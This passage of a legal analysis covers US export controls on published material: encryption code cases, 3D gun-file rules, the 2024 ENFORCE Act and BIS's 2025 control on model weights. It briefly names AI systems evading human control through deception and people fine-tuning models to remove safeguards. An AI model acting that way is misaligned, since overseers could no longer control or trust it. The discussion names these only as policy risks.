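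By then the government had changed the rules again, so the court sent the case back for the district judge to consider the new rules and whether Junger could still challenge the scheme as a whole. *Junger* is the only one of the three cases with an appellate holding that still stands. The holding binds federal district courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee on whether source code is protected. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether a licensing requirement for such code is constitutional, or consider whether object code is protected.

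### Notice in place of a license

The White House announced a new encryption policy on September 16, 1999, about four months after Bernstein won his appeal. The litigation may have influenced the decision, but the stated reasons included privacy and electronic commerce. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on January 14, 2000.

People could now post public encryption source code without a license or a government review. They only had to send the agency the internet address or a copy of the code by the time of export, and they could do this by email. People who later used the code did not have to send their own notice. This rule covered code that developers could build into products without paying a royalty. The agency said it wrote the rule partly with open source development in mind. Public code that required a royalty also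 needed only a notice, under a different provision.

Under the old definition, posting code where a foreigner could get it was an export that needed a license. The new rule no longer required publishers to screen downloads. The agency said that posting code for anyone to download did not by itself mean that the publisher knew of a prohibited export. Deliberately sending the code to a prohibited recipient could still be a violation.

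A notice informs officials, but the publisher doesn't need their approval and can post the code at the same moment. This satisfied Karn, who let the court dismiss his case as moot and wrote that, for practical purposes, he had got everything he wanted. Under a similar rule for weights, BIS would learn which models were available and where, but anyone could have copied the files by the time an official read the email.

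The code had still not regained the publication exemption. Legally, it was subject to the EAR and traveled under a license exception. Later changes went further:

- In October 2000 the agency amended the encryption rules again, as the Federal Register (2000) records, and extended similar treatment to object code that was free to the public and came from eligible source code.
- In 2016 it moved the notice requirement out of the license exception and into § 742.15(b), according to a law firm's note, *BIS Publishes New Encryption Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) also amended § 734.7.
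- In March 2021 it dropped reporting requirements for certain encryption items, as the trade-law notice *Export regulations revised to eliminate reporting requirements for certain encryption items* explains.

Under the current § 742.15(b), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), publicly available encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, even if commercial users must pay a royalty. The publisher must send an email only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography," which roughly means methods that no recognized standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The Linux Foundation gives open source developers the same test. A BIS guidance page still describes the email as a general condition, so a cautious publisher might send one anyway.

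In the eCFR, section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software in ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR, with an exception for public object code whose source code meets the conditions in § 742.15(b). A company that gives away a 5D002 program but keeps the source code secret can therefore still be subject to the EAR. Many free phone apps avoid this because their developers can classify them as mass-market products under a different entry.

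### Are weights like source code?

Weights resemble object code more than source code, because no one writes them or can read them as a text. Researchers study weights by running programs that measure them, much as a biologist examines a cell, rather than by reading the numbers to learn what a colleague meant.

Anyone relying on *Bernstein* or *Junger* to protect model weights faces a serious problem. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher found that source code was expressive because people write it for other people to read. In *Junger*, Martin protected it because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer can't easily claim that weights serve either purpose. The developer's paper and code do explain ideas, but a rule covering only weights would still let the developer publish both, just as Karn was free to export the book.

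A developer could still argue that publishing weights is part of scientific communication, since other researchers need them to check its claims. Fletcher gave some support to this when she noted that cryptographers compile and test each other's source code. But she described testing as an added benefit of a text that already expressed ideas. People can also test object code, whose status she left open. The developer could also cite Martin's opinion, which pointed out that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Arnold Schoenberg's music, though their message can't easily be put into words. But painters and composers make their work for people to see or hear, whereas people read a model's answers rather than its weights, and the developer doesn't write the answers either.

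Other parts of the reasoning do not depend on whether people can read the material. Both appeals courts rejected the idea that material loses protection because it has a useful function. Fletcher also wrote that a rule aimed only at exports still burdens an American speaker. She objected to the licensing process because it gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadlines and did not provide for court review. A licensing system for weights could easily have the same defects. But these arguments help a developer only if a court first accepts that publishing weights is expression, or is at least closely connected to it. Otherwise the First Amendment does not require special safeguards for the license.

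The government's own arguments from the 1990s fit weights better than they fit source code. Clinton's distinction between function and information was hard to apply to Snuffle, which couldn't encrypt anything as Bernstein wrote it and existed largely to make a point, but it is much easier to apply to weights, which people download almost entirely to run. Nelson's description of source code as a tool that few people understand is also more accurate for weights. Richey's analysis applies directly to weights, because he assumed that the code was speech and upheld the control anyway.

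The exemption for print would also matter less for model weights. The government looked foolish in *Karn* because someone abroad could, with enough work, use the freely exportable book to recreate the export-controlled disk. A model with 70 billion parameters, printed at 500 numbers to the page, would fill 140 million pages, so a rule that controlled weights only in electronic form would be hard to evade by printing them.

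Foreign availability could be a better argument for developers than it was for Karn. If comparable models are already free to download from other countries, controlling an American one may do little to keep the capability from anyone. Richey would have left that judgment to the President. Under Martin's approach, the government would need evidence that the control reduced the harm, but only if the developer first persuaded the court that weights are speech.

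## Computer files for printing guns

Files for making guns resemble model weights more closely than encryption source code does, because people download them mainly to run on a machine. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, and a computer-controlled mill cuts one out of a block of metal. Defense Distributed, a gun-rights group based in Texas, began posting gun files in 2012 for anyone in the world to download free. The best known was for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department restricted the files in 2013 and agreed in 2018 to lift the restrictions, but several states sued to keep them. In 2020 the Commerce Department kept some of the restrictions by adding one paragraph to the publication exemption.

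### The 2013 letter and the Texas lawsuit

People had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times before the State Department intervened, International Business Times reported. On May 8, 2013, the department wrote to Defense Distributed that the group might have exported controlled technical data without permission. It gave the group three weeks to request official rulings on whether the weapons rules covered its files, and told it to take the files down in the meantime. TCT Magazine's *The Liberator de-liberated* reproduced the letter.

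Defense Distributed complied. The export lawyer Burns (2013) noticed that the department seemed unsure whether the plans were technical data, and doubted that it could get them back now that they were public. The department took nearly two years to rule. According to Lawfare, it decided that six of the original files and several new ones were controlled.

In 2015 Defense Distributed sued the State Department and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it post files during the case, but the district judge refused. Writing for a two-to-one majority of the Fifth Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Judge Davis (2016) upheld the refusal without deciding whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export. He compared the harm each side would suffer from a wrong decision on the injunction. Wrongly refusing it would deprive Defense Distributed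 of its rights for a time, while wrongly granting it would leave the files online "essentially forever" on foreign websites.

Defense Distributed objected that the Liberator files were already on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Davis answered that the group also wanted to post new ones, including files for milling the metal lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The other parts attach to the lower receiver, which is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm.

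This argument applies to any file that people want to copy, because nobody can undo its publication. A government that persuades a court of the danger will therefore usually win at this early stage. A developer asking for permission to post weights during a lawsuit would have the same problem.

Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought "export" meant shipping goods abroad in the course of trade, and that posting a file in the United States for free was publication. She wrote that the State Department had never enforced the munitions rules against an internet posting, although it had claimed the power to do so for encryption code in the 1990s. Justice Department lawyers had advised around 1980 that reviewing unclassified technical data before publication would probably be unconstitutional. The State Department also conceded that people could share the same files at American conferences and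 libraries, which foreigners can visit.

Jones considered the rule content-based because the department objected to files about guns but not to files for printing jewelry or kitchen supplies. The government would therefore have to pass the strictest First Amendment test. In 2012, in the case of a man caught taking submarine technology to China on CDs, the Ninth Circuit had found the weapons rules content-neutral because they define technical data by its function. Jones replied that a design file does not make anything by itself. The user has to supply a printer, materials, some skill and more software, so she thought the file differed from a blueprint only in degree.

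The full court declined to reconsider the case in the Fifth Circuit's *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2017).

### The settlement and the states' first suit

The government had won every round so far, but it settled in 2018. The State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily and to send Defense Distributed a letter allowing it to publish (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Litigation Highlight*, 2019). A group of states sued in Seattle, and a federal judge blocked the arrangement just before it was due to take effect. In November 2019, the judge set it aside altogether.

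In May 2018 the department had also proposed a more lasting change, which was to move most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms, and the files for making them, from its Munitions List to Commerce's control. But Commerce's rules contained the publication exemption, and BIS at first proposed to leave it unchanged. That would have let anyone free a gun file from export control by posting it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received nearly 3,000 comments on its proposal, many about this problem. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, which it issued in January 2020, added § 734.7(c).

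### What § 734.7(c) covers

In the current text in the eCFR, a file stays under the EAR despite being online if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver. A file for a barrel or a grip does not count.
- The firearm falls under one of four entries on the control list. BIS originally named only ECCN 0A501, which covered rifles, pistols and revolvers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added three more in April 2024. Shotguns have entries of their own, which are not among the four, so files for printing one seem to fall outside the paragraph.
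- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format. The paragraph gives two examples, AMF, a format for 3D printing, and G-code, a list of movements for a machine to carry out.
- It is ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that will use it to make the frame, the receiver or the whole gun.

Which files the rule covers depends on the phrase "ready for insertion." A computer-aided design (CAD) file describes an object's shape, and the user needs another program to turn that shape into machine movements. BIS explained that it was concerned with computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, which a machine can execute. But free software can convert a CAD file into a CAM file in minutes. BIS's example of an AMF file is also confusing, because an AMF file describes a shape too and usually needs converting. The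 gun-control group Everytown criticized the Commerce rules as too weak in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, and the states argued in court that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them.

Files that meet the conditions need a license before they go abroad. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions* reported that licenses last four years and that applicants must give details such as caliber and barrel length. BIS also expects applicants to name the parties and the end use. Someone posting a file for anyone to download can't do that, so in practice the requirement nearly bans posting files where foreigners can download them.

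### Why BIS wrote it so narrowly

Some commenters wanted BIS to control information about printing guns even when it was public in other forms. BIS declined, saying that books, magazines and websites already describe how to make firearms in great detail, and that its policy under ECRA was to restrict exports only as far as necessary. It also wanted to respect what it called a "longstanding tradition" of encouraging the free exchange of ideas.

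The First Amendment was another reason. BIS maintained that it could limit these files because they were "functional in nature," able to make a machine turn raw material into a gun. People could still discuss the technology, print it in a book, or pass the files by hand or mail to other Americans within the country. BIS was probably trying to avoid a repeat of the government's fight over source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, and exempting everything except machine-ready files put it in a much better position.

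BIS admitted that printed guns had no significant military usefulness. It instead justified having a control at all by citing foreign policy and security interests, such as fighting arms trafficking and keeping guns from dangerous organizations.

### One paragraph, and no court to review it

In 2020 BIS overrode the publication exemption for gun files through an ordinary rule, in a paragraph that had not been in its proposal. Congress had not passed a law about gun files, so BIS relied on ECRA's general purposes, which include controlling the spread of conventional weapons, and on Congress's wish for a system with "the flexibility to be adapted to address new threats." The President had ordered the 1996 override for encryption.

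That last point gave opponents grounds to challenge the rules. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rules came out, arguing that both departments had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. The district judge found that they would probably win. He mainly faulted the way Commerce had added § 734.7(c), but his order blocked only the State Department's rule, and only as it applied to gun files. Those files therefore stayed on the Munitions List after the rest of the transfer took effect in March 2020.

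In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that courts could not hear the complaint. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation of items for the Munitions List, and Judge Nelson, writing for the majority, read this to include decisions to remove items. He held that the states could not challenge the Commerce rule either, because ECRA exempts Commerce's export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, and without those provisions the federal government keeps its immunity from suit. Judge Whaley dissented, objecting that this left a new regulatory system without oversight.

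The ruling took effect on May 26, 2021, and control of the files passed to Commerce (Federal Register, 2021). The ruling gives BIS a lot of freedom to narrow the publication exemption, at least in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, including California. Opponents there cannot challenge BIS for skipping a procedural step or reasoning badly. But the states that sued had not brought a First Amendment claim, and the ruling does not settle whether a publisher could bring one.

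### Whether gun files are speech

The most important decision on that question so far concerns a state law rather than export control. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions for 3D printing a gun, unless the recipient was a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026.

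Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. A court must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code communicates. Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as tools, like a compass.

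She also discussed *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that even object code can be speech when one programmer uses it to inform another, but it upheld the ban on posting the program because the law targeted what the program did.

Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had listed its file types and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining what each one communicated or how people used it. It had declined the district judge's offer to let it add such facts. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* argues that the court's logic "fully applies" to functional gun-printing code. That seems a fair prediction for G-code, but it goes further than the court did. Bloomberg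 Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) finds some good news for technology companies, since the court accepted that code can be protected.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. One question it raises, according to its *Application for Extension* (2026), is whether a publisher has to show "expressiveness" file by file. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

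If Krause's approach stands, a developer who claims a right to publish weights will need evidence that people use the weights to communicate.

### Did the files stay available?

The 2013 order did not remove the Liberator files from the internet. Davis and Jones, who agreed on little else, both wrote in 2016 that the files were still on The Pirate Bay. Other people had also kept designing guns, and Jones cited plans already online for printed handguns that fired six or eight shots.

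The controls did change Defense Distributed's own conduct. It took its files down in 2013 and posted nothing new while it waited for approval. For part of 2018, after New Jersey threatened legal action, it mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards. Since 2020 it has published online again, but it screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license. Defense Distributed, an identifiable American publisher, mostly obeyed the controls, but other people kept circulating copies of its early files anonymously. The court records do not show how many people abroad used those copies to make a gun, or how many more would have done so without the controls.

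### How far the comparison with weights goes

Like gun files, model weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall, so controls are most useful before the first posting. That is why Davis cared about the files that Defense Distributed had not yet published. BIS's distinction between ideas and functional files, like the one Clinton made in 1996, would also be easy to apply to weights.

The comparison is weaker in defining what to control. BIS could describe a gun file by the object it makes and the machine that makes it, and could leave out nearly everything else that people publish about guns. The same model weights may be used to translate a letter, debug a program and help plan an attack, so a rule that kept them off the internet would block all of these uses. A paragraph for weights modeled on § 734.7(c) would have to identify dangerous models by something like training compute, and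 BIS could not as easily call it narrow.

On the other hand, BIS justified a control on files that it admitted had little military value. It would have a much stronger security argument for controlling a model that could help a foreign army or a terrorist group.

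## The ENFORCE Act of 2024

BIS narrowed the publication exemption for gun files on its own, but some members of Congress wanted to give the agency explicit powers over AI models. On May 8, 2024, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act, or ENFORCE Act. It would have let the Commerce Department require licenses for AI systems that threaten national security, including their weights. The committee approved it 43–3 two weeks later, but the full House never voted on it.

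The bill did not mention publication or open models. McCaul said it would not affect open models, while civil-liberties groups said it would let Commerce stop people from posting models online.

### The gap its sponsors saw

BIS could stop a company from selling advanced chips to China, but McCaul doubted that it could stop the sale of a model trained on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) said that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems. A leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license.

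The law firm Fenwick thought the gap was smaller, calling it a "perceived gap" in *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024). ECRA already let BIS identify and control emerging technologies, and BIS had used its powers on a few specific uses of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, wrote in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) that what a model can do depends on its weights, and that it was unclear whether BIS's authority over software extended to them.

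In January 2025, BIS added closed weights to the control list, relying on ECRA as it stood. No court ruled on whether ECRA gave it that authority, but the agency evidently did not think it needed H.R. 8315 to control ordinary exports of weights. The bill would have made a bigger difference to BIS's power over what Americans do, and perhaps over material that the EAR exclude.

### What counted as a "covered" system

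The bill defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of artificial intelligence, expressly including model weights. The new powers applied only to a "covered artificial intelligence system," for which the bill gave an interim definition. AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text.

Under the interim definition, a system was covered if it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy, or "could foreseeably be modified" to do so. The bill gave three examples:

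- making it substantially easier to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

Safeguards made no difference. A model with one of these capabilities was covered even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

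The bill also covered systems that had not shown any such capability but could reasonably be expected to. One ground for expecting this was that a system resembled, or performed as well as, models in which dangerous capabilities had emerged unexpectedly. This would have let BIS act before anyone had demonstrated the danger. But developers would have had little idea whether their systems were covered, because the bill did not name a test, a score or an amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 operations that other rules have used.

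According to *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), a letter from SIIA, the software industry's main trade association, the bill's definition came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. But the sponsors had loosened it. The order covered only models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were useful across a wide range of contexts, and could "easily" be modified to be dangerous. The bill dropped the size and general usefulness requirements and changed "easily" to "foreseeably." A small model built only to design proteins could have met the bill's definition but not the order's.

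The reference to modification was a particular problem for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further. The Register, a technology news site, argued that many of the most popular models of 2024 could fall under the definition, since people routinely fine-tuned models like Meta's Llama 2 for new tasks or to remove their safeguards. This was probably an overstatement, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge or skills it lacked, and Llama 2 would have been little help to a weapons designer. Still, the developer of a more capable open model could not have escaped the definition by making the original version safe.

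In *AI Export Controls*, the think tank American Action Forum also worried that the definition could cover ordinary commercial products such as face-recognition systems, whether they are used to check passengers at an airport or identify targets in a war zone.

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control Advanced AI Systems*, the sponsors said that the bill would give BIS no authority over "existing systems or advanced systems that do not threaten national security." The bill's definition did exclude harmless systems, at least in principle. But it had no cutoff date, so an existing model was covered if it was dangerous enough.

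### Who could change the definition

The bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 365 days to replace the interim definition by regulation, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary could later update the definition "as necessary," again after consulting them. The interim definition had no expiry date, so it would have stayed in force if Commerce missed the deadline.

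The bill gave Commerce little guidance on the final definition. It required the department to consider "technical and non-technical factors," including those that would best promote national security. Commerce could have adopted a narrow definition based on tests of dangerous capabilities, or a broader one than the one in the bill. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, expected the administration to ask for public comment, according to The Register. BIS often asks for comment, but the bill did not require it, and ECRA exempts the agency from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

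### Power over exports and over people

H.R. 8315 would have let the President require Americans to get a Commerce Department license before exporting a covered system. The committee stressed that this licensing requirement was optional. BIS could have imposed it, limited it to a few companies or not used it at all.

The bill would also have let the President require US persons, wherever they were, to get a license for any activity that "may support" the design, development, production or use of a covered system. ECRA already allowed similar controls on Americans' work on weapons. In *US lawmakers advance bill to make it easier to curb exports of AI models*, Alper (2024) reported for Reuters that the bill would give Commerce express authority to bar Americans from working with foreigners on dangerous AI.

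The committee's examples were about China. BIS could require American laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. It could also respond if American researchers in Chinese laboratories were helping to build systems capable of producing advanced bioweapons.

The operative text was much broader than these examples because it did not require a foreign partner. Read literally, it could have required a license for an engineer in Seattle to fix a bug in a covered model for an American employer. A court might well have read it more narrowly, since ECRA is a law about exports and foreign threats. The breadth mattered for open models because posting weights arguably supports their use, so BIS might have been able to require a license for posting without first establishing that posting was an export.

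The same powers applied to "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government had identified as essential to national security through an existing ECRA process, which includes public notice and comment. The licensing section listed covered AI systems separately, which suggests that they did not have to go through that process.

### The committee's amended version

The committee amended the bill before approving it on May 22, 2024. The legislative tracker LegiScan's entry, *US HB8315* (2024), records the vote but still lists the introduced version as the latest text. The committee's changes are therefore harder to establish than McCaul's original proposal.

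Before the vote, Dean said that the definitions of AI and AI systems were temporary. In the introduced bill, only the definition of a *covered* system was temporary. Either the amended version made more of the definitions temporary or Dean was being imprecise.

The committee does not seem to have added any protection for open models. The Register found none the day after the vote, although it may have been reading the introduced version. Better evidence is that when the bill's supporters defended it against this criticism in September, they relied on BIS's existing practice, not on any clause in the bill. They would almost certainly have mentioned a clause protecting open models if there had been one.

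### Could Commerce have stopped people from posting models?

The day before the vote, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to the committee. They said that the bill would allow Commerce to "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems (ACLU, 2024).

The groups reasoned that posting a model makes it available abroad and is therefore an export. They knew about the publication exemption in § 734.7 but doubted that it would always apply. Many "open" models come with conditions, such as a ban on harmful uses, which the groups thought might disqualify the models from the exemption. This was not their strongest argument, since a model probably still counts as published if its license limits only how it is used.

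The groups also raised a First Amendment objection. They acknowledged a debate over whether weights are speech, but noted that the bill covered entire AI systems, including their source code, which the Sixth Circuit had held in *Junger* to be protected. The government might therefore have to show that the dangers were real and that the law was narrowly tailored to them. The groups doubted that it could, because the three dangers listed in the bill were only examples and they knew of no evidence, as of May 2024, that AI appreciably increased the risk of any of them. BIS could have avoided part of this problem by requiring licenses for weights but not for source code.

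McCaul said at the committee meeting that the bill would let BIS write controls on "closed AI systems" without "affecting open-source models" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024), which people from four other organizations also signed, gave a fuller reply in September. The signatories, who described themselves as supporters of open-source AI, argued that BIS already exempted open-source technology and did not consider publication an export. They also argued that nobody would develop open-source systems specialized for threats like bioweapons or hypersonic missiles.

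The first argument was right that BIS leaves published technology outside the EAR, but BIS can also treat publication as an export, as its predecessor did for encryption code in 1996. The second argument did not match the bill, which applied to models based on what they could do, or could foreseeably be modified to do, regardless of why they were built. The letter also recommended distinguishing publicly available models from "certain licensed advanced open-source models." That wording is unclear, but the letter seems to accept that some open models might need a license.

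McCaul's assurance had no basis in the bill's text either. The definition of an AI system included model weights and did not distinguish between open and closed ones. A court might have considered a chairman's remarks if the text were ambiguous, but BIS could have argued that the text was clear.

H.R. 8315 would have left the decision about open models to BIS. The bill neither preserved nor repealed the publication exemption. Because the exemption is a regulation, BIS would have remained free to amend it, as it had done for gun files in 2020.

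The bill may have gone further by allowing the President to require licenses for covered systems, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter." The sponsors took this wording from ECRA's existing provision on weapons proliferation, where it makes sense because other agencies control most nuclear devices and missiles. Its effect on AI would have been different because published models are the most obvious group of AI systems outside the Commerce Department's control. BIS could have argued that Congress had authorized it to license published models even if § 734.7 stayed the same. A developer could have replied that Congress would not make such a large change through a borrowed phrase.

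The bill's last section raised a similar problem by amending the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US economic sanctions. Under IEEPA, the President generally may not restrict exports of "informational materials," such as books and films, except for certain material that export control law already covers. The committee described the amendment as replacing a reference to a repealed 1979 law with one to ECRA. But under the old wording, some controls counted toward this exception only to the extent that they served nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy, and the new wording dropped that limit. If BIS had used ECRA to control a published model, the developer would have had a weaker claim to IEEPA's protection as well.

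The ACLU's coalition asked for the bill, or the committee's report on it, to direct BIS to make sure that the existing exemption covered open AI systems. Putting that instruction in the bill would have turned McCaul's assurance into law.

### Objections to licensing closed models

SIIA objected to licensing even for closed models. It argued in its letter that licenses would delay new models and create an opportunity for foreign companies with weaker safety practices. It preferred to let the reporting system under Biden's executive order develop first, with the new US AI Safety Institute testing the most capable models. It also said that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment rather than on models.

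SIIA also argued that licensing does not suit AI because covered systems are "constantly learning and adapting." Companies do update their models often, and a license for one version might not cover the next. But a set of weights is a file that does not change unless someone trains it further. BIS would have found it easier to identify the file than to decide whether the model was dangerous.

The American Action Forum was concerned that, under the deemed-export rule, universities might need licenses before their foreign students could work with a controlled model. Publishing the model would normally avoid this, but only as long as BIS kept the publication exemption for AI models.

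The think tank suggested that Congress could instead block foreign access to the underlying models while letting companies offer applications overseas. Companies with closed models might have found this rule easier to accept, but it would have restricted open weights much more than McCaul's stated plan, because publishing the weights gives everyone the underlying model.

### The Commerce Department's advice in July 2024

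While the House was considering the bill, another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was preparing advice on open weights that Biden had requested in his executive order. In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew, possibly by restricting access to some models.

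NTIA took the security concerns behind H.R. 8315 seriously. In the chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, it warned that foreign militaries could run open models on their own computers without the American developer knowing how they used them. Companies abroad could also save the cost of training a model from scratch and learn from the design of an American one. This could undercut US controls on chips, which are meant to make training expensive for China. In a comment cited by NTIA, the Center for a New American Security said that leading Chinese laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed similarly.

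In support of closed models, OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its models. This would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights themselves. But NTIA noted that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available, so withholding weights might not keep a determined adversary away from American AI.

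But NTIA also thought that open models could strengthen alliances and make developing countries more likely to build on American technology instead of a rival's. It described the "marginal risk," or how much open weights added to what foreign militaries could do without them, as "unknown."

NTIA's advice did not bind BIS, and H.R. 8315 would not have made it binding. Congress could have given BIS the power to control open weights, and BIS could have chosen not to use it until the evidence changed. New evidence emerged later in 2024. As American Action Forum recounted, Reuters reported that research institutions tied to China's military had used Llama to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. McCaul had warned about companies selling closed models to China, but Llama was available for free.

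### The end of the bill

After the committee vote, supporters tried to add the ENFORCE Act to the annual defense bill. *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions*, by the law firm Akin, lists it among the amendments that members had filed. The attempt evidently failed, because in September the Foundation for American Innovation and its allies were still urging the House to pass the act. They welcomed the House's recent passage of the Remote Access Security Act, a companion bill on foreign use of American chips through the cloud.

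*ENFORCE Act* (2024), an entry on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, shows no action after the committee vote. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and McCaul does not appear to have reintroduced it. The name has since caused some confusion because a 2025 bill, H.R. 4831, has the same short title. That bill concerns child safety, according to PolicySoup's *ENFORCE Act* (2025).

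In April 2026, the same committee approved another bill on AI models, H.R. 8283, by 43–0. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) described the bill as a response to foreign adversaries "extracting key technical features" of American models. Its official title limits it to "closed-source" models. McCaul had distinguished between open and closed models in his speech but not in his 2024 bill. In August 2026, a House member proposed having the Commerce Department support the adoption of American open models (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). These bills suggest that some House members had come to see open models as worth promoting.

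### Senator Hawley's ban on AI exports to China

On January 29, 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. While McCaul's bill would have let officials decide which dangerous systems needed a license, Hawley's would have banned exports of AI technology to China outright, along with imports of AI technology from China, joint research and American investment in Chinese AI.

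Hawley's bill did not limit the export ban to models with dangerous capabilities. It also did not depend on the EAR, so a developer could not have assumed that the publication exemption in § 734.7 applied. If posting weights on a website accessible from China counted as exporting them there, the bill would have made it illegal to publish even a small, harmless model in the usual way.

A developer might have tried to comply by blocking downloads from China, much as Defense Distributed screens its visitors. But anyone elsewhere who downloaded the weights could have reposted them without the block. The import ban would also have affected Americans who had never published a model, because downloading DeepSeek's weights could have counted as importing Chinese AI technology.

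## The January 2025 diffusion rule and its control on closed weights

The ENFORCE Act expired when the old Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Ten days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing powers under ECRA to control model weights through the diffusion rule. The rule mostly covered advanced AI chips, requiring a license to export them anywhere in the world and setting quotas for most countries. It also added ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, to the Commerce Control List.

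BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply but abandoned the rule on May 13, so in practice nobody ever needed a license under 4E091. The entry is still useful because in it BIS worked out in detail how an export control could treat open and closed weights differently.

A company or government that wants a powerful model can train one, which takes thousands of advanced chips, or obtain someone else's. The chip controls restricted training, and BIS controlled weights to stop rivals from obtaining a trained model instead. BIS argued that a rival might learn or reverse engineer a model's architecture and code, but that these were of little use without the weights. It also worried that thieves would remove a model's safeguards and that nobody could recall the stolen copies.

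### The threshold of 10^26 operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights, or "parameters," of any AI model trained using 10^26 or more "operations," unless one of two exclusions applied. "Operations" meant the arithmetic of the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting or preparing the data.

In a technical note, BIS counted the operations for a very simple model and arrived at the standard approximation, C ≈ 6 × N × D. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, would just reach the threshold:

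6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute to reach 10^26.

BIS deliberately set the threshold above most existing models. It thought that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing, because people around the world already had copies and foreign developers offered comparable models. BIS expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten US security significantly easier. China has since used the same threshold in its own draft controls.

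McCaul's bill, by contrast, had listed dangerous capabilities but specified no amount of compute. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

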